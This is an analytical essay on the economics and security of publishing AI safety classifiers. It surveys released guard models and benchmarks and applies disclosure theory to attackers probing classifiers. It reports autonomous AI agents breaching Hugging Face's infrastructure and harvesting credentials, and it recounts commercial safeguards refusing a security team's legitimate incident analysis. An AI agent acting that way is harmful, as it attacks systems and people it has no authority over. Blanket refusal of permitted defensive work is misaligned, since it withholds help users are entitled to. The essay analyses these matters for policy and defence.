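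These firms mainly sell protection for the customer itself. One common threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. An email might contain a line telling an office assistant to forward confidential files. The company that loses the files bears the damage, so it has a reason to pay for a defence. A filter that stops a chatbot explaining how to grow a pathogen mostly protects people outside the company, so a business customer gains little from it directly unless a harmful answer would bring it a lawsuit or bad publicity. Willingness to pay may therefore depend more on who suffers a harm than on how serious it is.

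### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when an AI provider's customers bear the damage its product causes. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer travelers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes causes trouble, such as by giving unqualified legal advice to someone who wants to cancel a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

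The players move in this order:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much to invest in further safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete by deciding how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with the competition in the last step. Safety enters through each firm's cost of producing one unit:

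c = a + b / n^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the effective number of examples used in safety training, *b* sets the size of the added cost from imperfect training, and *β* sets how quickly that added cost shrinks as *n* grows. (This *b* is different from the *b* in the earlier formula for the loss from publishing.) In the full model, *n* combines the provider's examples with the firm's own. The provider's examples count for less because they are less relevant to any one firm's business.

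Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.5. With 100 examples, the safety term is 0.2 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.02. With 400 examples it falls to 0.01, and with 1,600 it falls to 0.005. If costs are in dollars per booking and an agency handles a million bookings, the first 300 additional examples save it $10,000 and the next 1,200 save it $5,000. Even an agency that doesn't care about safety for its own sake will pay a higher fee for a safer model, as long as the increase is smaller than the saving.

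The provider may still invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement would cost it $600,000 and save each of ten agencies $100,000, a net gain of $400,000 for the industry as a whole. If bargaining gives the provider half of the agencies' savings, it would receive $500,000 and lose $100,000, so it does not go ahead. All ten agencies would be better off if they agreed to pay it more, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has spent the money. By then the provider cannot recover the money by walking away, so having spent it does not help the provider demand a higher fee.

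Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. Each invests in safety partly to take business from the others, so together they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. They will also pay the provider for work that saves them this expense. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

The main analysis has only one provider, which is its most important limit for the question of competitive advantage. The higher fee shows that safety can be worth money to customers, but there is no competitor for a safer AI model to win customers from. With several equally safe providers, competition would probably push the fee down and leave most of the benefit with the agencies. The analysis covers lesser harms such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophes, and it does not consider what happens if the provider publishes its safety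 work. The result also comes from a theoretical model, so it depends on assumptions rather than observed sales.

One of those assumptions is that extra investment in safety never makes the model less useful. Tsoy justifies this by treating the investment as more training data, which helps a model find the best balance between caution and helpfulness. In practice, safeguards sometimes miss that balance, and customers notice.

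### When safeguards drive customers away

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of the model host Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. From there the agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted a language model to help reconstruct the attack.

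The team first tried leading models from commercial providers. The work required submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

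Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes how quickly the story became an argument about safeguards in general. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that a company under attack can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that when Chinese models handle a task, limiting American models on it only makes American firms less competitive. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), though he accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Ng ended his letter with a call to defend them.

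In its more restrained written account, Hugging Face says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it passed its experience on to the providers. It also had another reason to prefer a model on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within its own systems. It might have chosen GLM 5.2 for that reason alone if it had thought of it first. The providers lost one job, and nothing in the disclosure indicates that Hugging Face stopped using their models for other work.

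Even so, this is the kind of switch Sernau predicted in his Google memo. Forlini cites reports that GLM 5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Most businesses could not have switched so easily, because few have the hardware and staff to run such a large model during an emergency.

The safeguard failed Hugging Face because it was inaccurate, and a more accurate one might have kept the customer. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in a hundred is a small nuisance to a marketing department, but it can make the product useless to a security team, because nearly all of that team's requests look like attacks. Security teams might pay extra for a product that reliably recognised legitimate defenders. "Better safeguards" in the first premise therefore has to mean more accurate ones, since stricter filters can reduce harm while losing sales.

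Customers may also object to a rule that works as the developer intended. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm", whichever way the courts decide, and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Coding ability and price were not at issue, so the dispute shows the effect of restrictions more clearly than market share does. But the customer was a government with political motives, and some private buyers may trust Anthropic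 more for having refused.

Both cases count against the premise, partly because lost sales are easier to see than retained ones. A customer annoyed by a blocked request may write about it, but when a filter prevents a scandal, nobody sees which customers would have left over it.

Weak safeguards can also stop a sale. In June 2026, according to Forlini, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's restrictions on cyberattacks. A stronger safeguard might have been very valuable to Anthropic, even if no customer had asked for one.

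A serious safety failure does not necessarily drive away a developer's customers either. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI identified its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, as the source of the attack. Some customers should have left if businesses chose suppliers mainly for their safety record, but Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported from Ramp's data in late August that OpenAI was recovering against Anthropic. 方's figures from earlier that month show that the share of US businesses paying OpenAI rose by about a quarter of a percentage point, and that GPT-5.6 Sol took 23% of spending on language models, about twice as much as Fable 5. The attack came from an internal test and did not harm OpenAI's paying customers, many of whom have contracts that take months to change.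 A failure in a product they were using might have hurt the company more.

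## What rivals can learn and use from a release

Even if customers pay for a safeguard, publishing it gives away an advantage only if the release contains the part they pay for and rivals can use that part sooner than they could have built their own. Both conditions depend on what rivals already know and can download for free.

### Spillovers and absorptive capacity

A spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that anyone could freely use knowledge that leaves a firm, which would discourage firms from doing research. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that firms also do research so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

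In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, a team that has trained its own safety classifiers should learn more from a rival's technical paper than a team that has only bought classifiers.

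Cohen and Levinthal expected firms to find knowledge harder to absorb if it is complex, changes quickly, was not produced with their needs in mind, or exists only in people's heads. By these criteria, classifier weights are easy to absorb, since they come as a finished file for a job that every developer has to do. A routine for handling alerts is much harder to absorb, because it depends on the judgement of the people who follow it.

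They tested the theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. Spending rose more where basic science mattered to an industry than where applied science did. They had predicted this, reasoning that basic science is less targeted to a firm's needs, so the firm has to do more of its own research to absorb it. But they had no direct measure of how hard learning was, and the data come from manufacturing half a century ago.

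Their definition of a spillover excludes knowledge that has already lost its commercial value. Suppose a developer uses a new filter to sign three-year contracts with most large banks, then publishes it a year later. Rivals can copy the filter, but most large banks will be under contract for another two years.

Large competitors have the staff to understand and use almost anything another developer publishes, but they already have their own classifiers, so they need it less. A start-up with no safety team has more to gain from a release but will struggle with the parts that need expertise.

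### What each asset gives a rival

A rival can run published weights the day they are released. Shieldstral, a classifier from Mistral, fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the company's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page documents ready-made code that sends text to that model and returns its classification.

The rival then has to decide which rules the classifier should apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default categories or policy, so researchers who tested it for *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing classifier, had to write their own. A rival that copies another firm's published policy still has to check that the policy suits its own products and users.

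How the rival uses the classifier can matter as much as having it, because the same weights can give very different results. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules each and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. Their main score is the share of conversations for which the list was right or nearly right, averaged over four levels of strictness. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when it read the whole policy at once. It scored 52.4% when the researchers organised the relevant context and asked about one rule at a time, which required running the model at least 16 times for a typical conversation.

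A released safety tool can also work poorly in some languages. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 91.4% on English prompts and 55.5% on Indonesian ones. Indonesian is not among the 12 languages listed in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* model card, so a competitor in Jakarta would have to collect Indonesian examples and train the model further.

Published training data saves a rival a great deal, though it takes skill to use. Mistral built Shieldstral largely from 45.2 million text samples drawn from open datasets. The datasets disagreed about categories and labels, so staff designed a separate conversion process for each and used a language model to remove samples that seemed mislabelled. Calvi and colleagues then measured what each part of the data contributed on policies the model had not seen in training:

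| Training | F1 on unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|
| General model, no safety training | 0% |
| Public data added | 61.1% |
| Mistral's own generated examples added | 84.4% |
| Final blend of three models | 88.7% |

The untrained model's score of zero exaggerates the benefit of the public data, because that model classified everything as safe. Still, anyone with the same public datasets and enough skill could have reached roughly 61%. The next 23 points came from examples Mistral generated itself.

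A rival can also run a published test suite immediately, but it will learn only where its model fails. It still needs engineers to fix the failures.

Live misuse data, reviewers and escalation routines are the hardest to copy. Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who knows what, and who can help with a problem, as part of a firm's critical knowledge. A competitor that adopts a published alert routine still has to find out which of its engineers can tell a real breach from a false alarm.

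### The safeguards that are already free

Several large companies already give safeguards away. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and most of the others followed from 2024 onward:

| Tool and maker | Date | Licence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License | Text and images, 14 fixed categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | July 2024, image version 2025 | Gemma terms of use | Prompts and answers, under stated policies |
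| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Harmful content, attempts to evade safeguards, false statements, custom criteria |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Software that enforces rules around a model |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Prompts and answers in many languages |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Text, under the operator's own policy |
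| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Text and images, under the operator's own policy |

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for connecting checks to a model, so a firm could use it with any of the classifiers. NVIDIA also released a small classifier in 2026, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which accepts images and custom policies.

Meta's licence is the most restrictive on the list for a large competitor. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission to use the model, which Meta may refuse. That condition covers Google. A developer can therefore release a safeguard to nearly everyone and still legally bar its largest rivals from using it.

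### An independent comparison

Most published comparisons of classifiers come from firms promoting their own. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 classifiers from outside developers. Four models, two of them altered to stop them refusing, answered 1,993 harmless and dangerous prompts in English and Chinese. Three other language models labelled each prompt, each answer and the written reasoning behind it as safe or unsafe by majority vote. People reviewed cases where the labelling models could not support their verdict with an exact quotation.

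The F1 scores for some of the best-known classifiers, and for the two top scorers, were:

| Classifier | Prompts | Final answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

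The ranking is less certain than the decimal scores make it look. One of the three labelling models was Alibaba's Qwen, which may have favoured Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The test also used its own definitions of harm, while Llama Guard 4 was trained on Meta's. Meta leaves competitors out of its own results because, it says, classifiers trained on different policies cannot be compared directly. Granite Guardian was not among the 18 tested.

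### What a release adds to what rivals have

From a release, rivals gain only the new tool's improvement over the best one they could already get. If a developer publishes a filter that catches 90% of harmful answers when a free one already catches 85%, rivals gain five percentage points. In the formula for the loss from publishing, *r* is the share of profit that depends on the released parts, and it should include only the profit that depends on those five points.

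OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard seems to have added little for firms that wanted to sort messages into ordinary categories of harm. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were already public, and in the test by Wu and colleagues both did slightly better than the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts and final answers. On written reasoning, PolyGuard did better than that version and Qwen3Guard did worse.

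Gpt-oss-safeguard added more for operators who write their own policies. When Zhang and colleagues had classifiers check one rule at a time, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 52.4%, while ShieldLM, an earlier classifier that also accepts a user's own rules, scored 0.6%. A moderation start-up that relied on ShieldLM would have gained a great deal by switching.

A competing AI developer, by contrast, can instruct its own strong general-purpose model to act as a classifier. In the same study, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 52% when they read the whole policy at once, more than twice gpt-oss-safeguard's score. General-purpose models also took two of the top three places in *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests classifiers on several types of media and measures how often they wrongly flag harmless material.

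These general models are newer than gpt-oss-safeguard, so they show what a rival would lose without it now, not what a rival gained from its release in October 2025. In OpenAI's own test, the larger version scored almost 14 points higher than the untuned gpt-oss model, which was already free. That lead is a better guide to the gain at the time. General models also tend to cost more to run. The top scorer in *Omni-UBench* has 311 billion parameters, and the best specialised classifier has 7 billion. A free classifier may save a large developer more on computing than on research.

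Shieldstral, which Mistral released about nine months after gpt-oss-safeguard, gives some idea of how long OpenAI could have kept a lead by not publishing. By Mistral's own measurements, Shieldstral matched OpenAI's smaller model on ordinary text safety, with an average F1 of 84.9% for both, and came close on custom policies, with 91.3% against 94.1%. It has about a seventh as many parameters and answers without reasoning first.

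Mistral trained Shieldstral from its own base model, so it did not need OpenAI's weights. But it knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, and it had a public model to compare Shieldstral with. Without the release, Mistral might have taken longer than nine months. However, ShieldLM had already introduced the idea of custom rules, and Mistral might have started at the same time anyway.

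### Who uses released safeguards

Hugging Face's download counts are the most visible evidence of adoption. In spring 2026, its page for Llama Guard 4 showed 76,428 downloads in a month. Soon afterwards, the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* showed 59,013 in a month, and by August the page for the larger version showed 5,595. The difference in size probably explains much of the gap between the two OpenAI models, and Mozilla.ai recommends the smaller one as the practical default.

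These counts do not measure how much a safeguard is used. One company can download a model once and run it on a billion messages, while a researcher's automated test may download it again every night. The counts also exclude copies downloaded from other sites. For example, LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page separately lists 8,200 downloads through its program for running models on a personal computer. Readers also can't tell from the counts who downloaded a model or whether they put it into a product.

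Named users are harder to find. OpenAI says that SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. Testing a model is weaker evidence of use than deploying it, and none of the four competes with OpenAI in developing leading language models.

Some companies distribute their competitors' safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA both make AI models, but Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page offers OpenAI's classifier to cloud customers, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page offers Meta's. These listings show that the two companies expect customers to want the classifiers, but don't establish that either company uses them in its own products. None of these records shows a leading developer running a rival's classifier in its own chatbot.

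There is better evidence that competitors use each other's safety data. In 2022 Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. Wu and colleagues list it among the training data for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 3 and for Google's ShieldGemma. Two competitors therefore used Anthropic's data, but they gave away the classifiers they built with it, so Anthropic could download them.

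### Safety work that also improves the product

The strongest argument for secrecy is that some safety work makes a model more useful, so a rival that copies the work may win customers who have no interest in safety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main historical example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like the task they wanted. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways that this model scored highly. The researchers were working on a central problem in AI safety, which is how to get AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down.

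In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on its language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred answers from a tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion. The method had been published as safety research, but it also provided much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT later that year, and its competitors adopted it too.

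That history also weakens the argument for secrecy. OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than five years after the method became public and still reached the mass market first, as competitors with access to the same paper did not have a finished product.

A released classifier can serve as a training signal in much the same way as the model that predicted people's choices. The developer has its chatbot write several answers to a question, scores each with the classifier, and trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. Shieldstral suits this because it gives a score between 0 and 1. It answers a yes-or-no question by comparing its raw scores for the two words:

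s = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the raw score is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", *s* is about 0.88. Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how viruses spread, and it writes three replies. One refuses, one explains the subject safely, and one adds instructions for making a virus more contagious. The developer can ask Shieldstral whether each reply refuses and whether it is dangerous. Only the safe explanation should score low on both questions, so the developer trains the chatbot towards that reply. This makes the chatbot safer and less likely to refuse innocent questions, which customers would notice.

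A test suite helps less directly, by showing a developer what kinds of training examples to write. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had only quoted or denied. A rival could train its own model on thousands of quoted and denied claims, which would probably improve the model's general reading as well as its moderation.

The risk is greatest for tools that can judge more than harm. IBM designed Granite Guardian partly to catch false statements in answers based on documents, and business customers pay for that kind of accuracy. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can label content for purposes other than safety, so a rival could give it a policy about clear writing or good customer service. Llama Guard 4 carries less risk because its categories are fixed. Meta's licence also requires anyone who distributes a model improved with Llama Guard's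 output to begin that model's name with "Llama", which few competitors would want to do.

Even the flexible tools may give a rival little, since it can already use a strong general model to grade answers. Training methods and large sets of expert judgements are more valuable. A rival with the judgements behind OpenAI's Safety Reasoner could train its own models on them directly, but OpenAI has kept them private.

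### What developers publish and what they keep

Anthropic publishes the constitution that describes how Claude should think and behave, and since January 2026 anyone has been free to reuse the text. It has also released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another for deception and other harmful behaviour. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, the filters it developed to stop users getting help with weapons, but it did not release their weights.

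Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, so the document may be more useful to a rival than it looks. The rival could have its own model judge answers against the same principles and then train on the results. It would still need a capable model and a training team, and it could not tell from the document alone how Anthropic resolves conflicts between the principles in practice.

Other developers also publish some safety work and keep the rest:

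| Developer | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution, Petri, HH-RLHF data | Production classifiers |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, teen policies, some test data | Safety Reasoner, detailed internal policies |
| Google | ShieldGemma weights | Gemini's production filters |
| Meta | Llama Guard weights and categories | In-house test set |
| Mistral | Shieldstral weights and a detailed account of its training | The assembled training set |

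Tools for finding faults in models are the most widely shared. NVIDIA's August 2026 post *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the company's scanner, Garak, which checks models for data leaks and other weaknesses, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates simulated attacks. NVIDIA goes further than most by publishing datasets and training techniques with its Nemotron models, but it earns most of its money from chips.

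Developers that sell access to their own leading models generally keep their production classifiers private, so outsiders cannot measure how much better those classifiers are than the free ones. The clearest indication of the gap is still Safety Reasoner's six-point lead over the larger released model on OpenAI's private test.

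## Whether publishing a safeguard makes it easier to defeat

Attackers can download a published safeguard as easily as rivals can, and anyone with a copy of a classifier can study it for weaknesses. If attackers learn to get past it, customers have no reason to pay for it. A release could therefore destroy a developer's advantage even if no competitor used the tool.

A firm that keeps a safeguard private may be worried about attackers, competitors or both. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, treated these as two largely independent motives in a 2006 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which motive applies. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gives the example of Microsoft in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent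 (that is, in an ideal world)*. An antitrust settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors, except where disclosure might harm security. Anderson observed that Microsoft then began to identify far more of its systems as relevant to security than anyone had thought were.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The cipher is the procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is a value that the sender and receiver choose. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives a simple example in which the procedure replaces letters with numbers in order, and the key is the number that stands for A. If a key leaks, its owners can pick another, and everyone else's messages stay safe. If security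 depended on hiding the procedure, one leak would expose every user.

A safety classifier has no obvious key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning and thought it unreasonable to assume that the design of a defence will stay secret. They accepted that a defender may hide a small amount of information if it meets two conditions: the defender can easily replace it after a leak, and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. The parts of a classifier meet these conditions to different degrees:

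| Possible secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from someone who can only send queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | No, the developer has to retrain | Partly, since every answer reveals a little |
| Written policy | The wording is, the substance is not | No, users can infer some rules from refusals |
| Threshold for blocking a message | Yes | Partly |
| Random choices made afresh for each message | Yes, they change every time | Yes |

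A safeguard's policy cannot be replaced at will like a secret key, though it looks like the best candidate for one because an operator can edit it in minutes. A key is arbitrary, but a firm that forbids help with weapons cannot start allowing it just because someone has worked out the rule.

Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard can keep their own definitions and thresholds private even though the weights are public. This resembles the public procedure and private key that Kerckhoffs recommended, but it protects less than a good cipher, whose messages can't be read without the key. Someone who knows a weakness in how a classifier processes text may be able to exploit it under many different policies.

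*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each input with a secret key before the classifier processes it, while everything else about the system is public. This makes training more complicated, and the protection fails if attackers can see the system's internal workings. OpenAI's launch documents describe nothing like this for gpt-oss-safeguard.

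### Anderson's theorem

Even without a key, openness might not favour attackers, because defenders can study the same system. In 2002 Anderson proved that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel out exactly. He started from models of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and fix its flaws. Testers find the obvious flaws first and need longer and longer for each new one. In a large system, after *t* hours of testing and repair,

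failure rate ≈ K / t

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing halves the rate of failure.

Now suppose that closing the system makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If the defenders tested with full access and only the attackers face the harder search, the failure rate drops to K / (λt). But if the defenders' testers lacked access too, their *t* hours of work were worth only *t*/*λ*, and the advantage disappears:

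K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

If an open system has *K* equal to 1 and has been tested for 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the system is closed and *λ* is 5, the testers' work counts for only 2,000 hours, so easier flaws remain. But the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed, and so still needs about 10,000 hours.

Anderson argued that this result holds even when a developer's own staff have full access to a closed system and attackers do not, because outsiders soon do most of the testing. A software firm might have dozens of testers on its staff and tens of thousands of customers trying an early version, and the customers' contribution would far outweigh the staff's even if *λ* were 100. An AI developer can automate much of its internal testing, so it may keep more of the advantage of a closed classifier than Anderson expected.

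The theorem also assumes that there are many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson presented it mainly as a way to find out which departures from these assumptions matter, and classifiers violate several of the assumptions.

Quick repair is the most doubtful. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Classifiers may be harder to fix than mainframe software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note that a software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. They warn AI researchers against assuming the same of AI, where they think openness probably brings smaller security benefits. They draw a comparison with master-key systems in offices and hotels,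 among other examples. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in these systems that building owners could not fully remove without giving up master keys.

Flaws may also be related, so publishing one can help people find others. For about twenty years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as a defence. Publication set this off, but obscurity had allowed banks to rely on a weak design until then.

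An attacker has the advantage when a system has a very large number of rare flaws, whether the system is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker needs only one flaw and would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours would find roughly 1,000 flaws, which leaves a 99.9% chance of having missed the one the attacker found. A classifier may also have a very large number of rare flaws, since people can word a request in practically unlimited ways.

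### Swire's conditions

Swire used the example of a pit covered by leaves to explain when secrecy works. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next ones walk around it. A hidden pit works best when attackers rarely get a second try, learn little from the first, and cannot share what they learn. A high wall works even when everyone can see it. Swire also asked whether exposure leads the defender to build a better defense. He expected secrecy to do little for ordinary software, because attackers can try thousands of times with little effort and share their results online.

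His conditions give different answers for a classifier that the developer hosts and one that customers run themselves:

| Condition | Hosted by the developer | Run by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | The developer can limit requests and close accounts | Unlimited on a private copy |
| Learning | Attackers see only answers and refusals | Attackers can examine the whole model |
| Sharing | Fast, but a repair can make the news useless | Fast, and one weakness may affect every operator |
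| Repair | One change protects everyone | Each operator has to install a new version |

The limit on retries is imperfect, because attackers can open new accounts, but it makes secrecy more useful for hosted classifiers than for most software. Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's theory in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post to a security mailing list, arguing that researchers can run their own copy of a program as often as they like. Swire replied that they can't when it runs on someone else's system. Aitel conceded the point for web applications but considered them a rare exception. That exception is now the normal case for chatbots, because the leading developers host their own models.

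If a developer published the exact classifier it uses, attackers could practise on a private copy before trying the real service. The developer could still fix its own system in one step, but customers who had downloaded the classifier would have to wait for a new version and install it.

In 2004 Swire compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concluded that secrecy suits a military base, which knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve the defences. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders use a system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. A developer's hosted classifier is more like the military base. A filter used by thousands of independent forums is more like the system with many outside users, so the argument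 for publishing it is stronger, even though attackers can retry without limit.

Some evidence on how disclosure affects attackers comes from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Publishing a safeguard is probably less dangerous than these results suggest, because a published classifier doesn't show attackers where to look the way a disclosed flaw does.

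How quickly attackers learn is hard to predict. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, warned in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. AI has made old estimates less reliable. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a software flaw into a working attack, leaving less time to release a fix. Defenders use the same technology. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found those issues in 25 projects and that some led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. If both sides find flaws faster, quick repair matters more, which again favours a hosted classifier.

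### The dispute over OpenAI's release

A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, asked outside experts whether the release would make AI systems less secure. David Krueger, who teaches AI safety at the research institute Mila, warned that it would help people bypass these classifiers "and other similar safeguards". If he is right about similar safeguards, the release could also weaken the ones OpenAI kept private. Nolan also reported that attacks developed on open models sometimes work against closed ones.

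Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing defences might cause "short-term pain" but expected it to make them much harder to get around in the long term. He thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its main models because it has other safeguards, including staff who constantly look for weaknesses.

The long-term benefit depends on someone fixing the reported flaws. OpenAI asked for feedback on the release, but sorting through it takes work. Kelly (2026), in *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, reported that Google had paused a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its open-source software because most of the automated reports it received were invalid. Valid reports also cost money. Anderson noted that testers who can see the source code find more flaws early on, which the vendor's staff then have to fix.

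Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, favoured release. He argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, but that a free classifier would still help developers stop "less-determined folks". He said that he and his colleagues had stumbled on a method that defeated the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Trager did not describe the test, and the figure may no longer hold because developers have since introduced new models and safeguards.

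His argument leaves out the attackers between expert attackers, who don't need the release, and casual users, who can't exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but could not have discovered it themselves. The harm from publishing a classifier therefore depends on how many attackers are in this middle group, and none of the experts Nolan quoted estimated that number. An operator that had no filter before may still be safer with a published one, provided it doesn't take greater risks because it feels protected.

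### Partial and delayed release

Developers can publish a safety tool without publishing the safeguard they depend on. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but kept Safety Reasoner, the model in its products, private. Outsiders can therefore test only the published model, and a flaw they report may not exist in Safety Reasoner. Making the two models more alike would make these reports more useful to OpenAI, but it would also make the published model more useful to attackers who want to practice.

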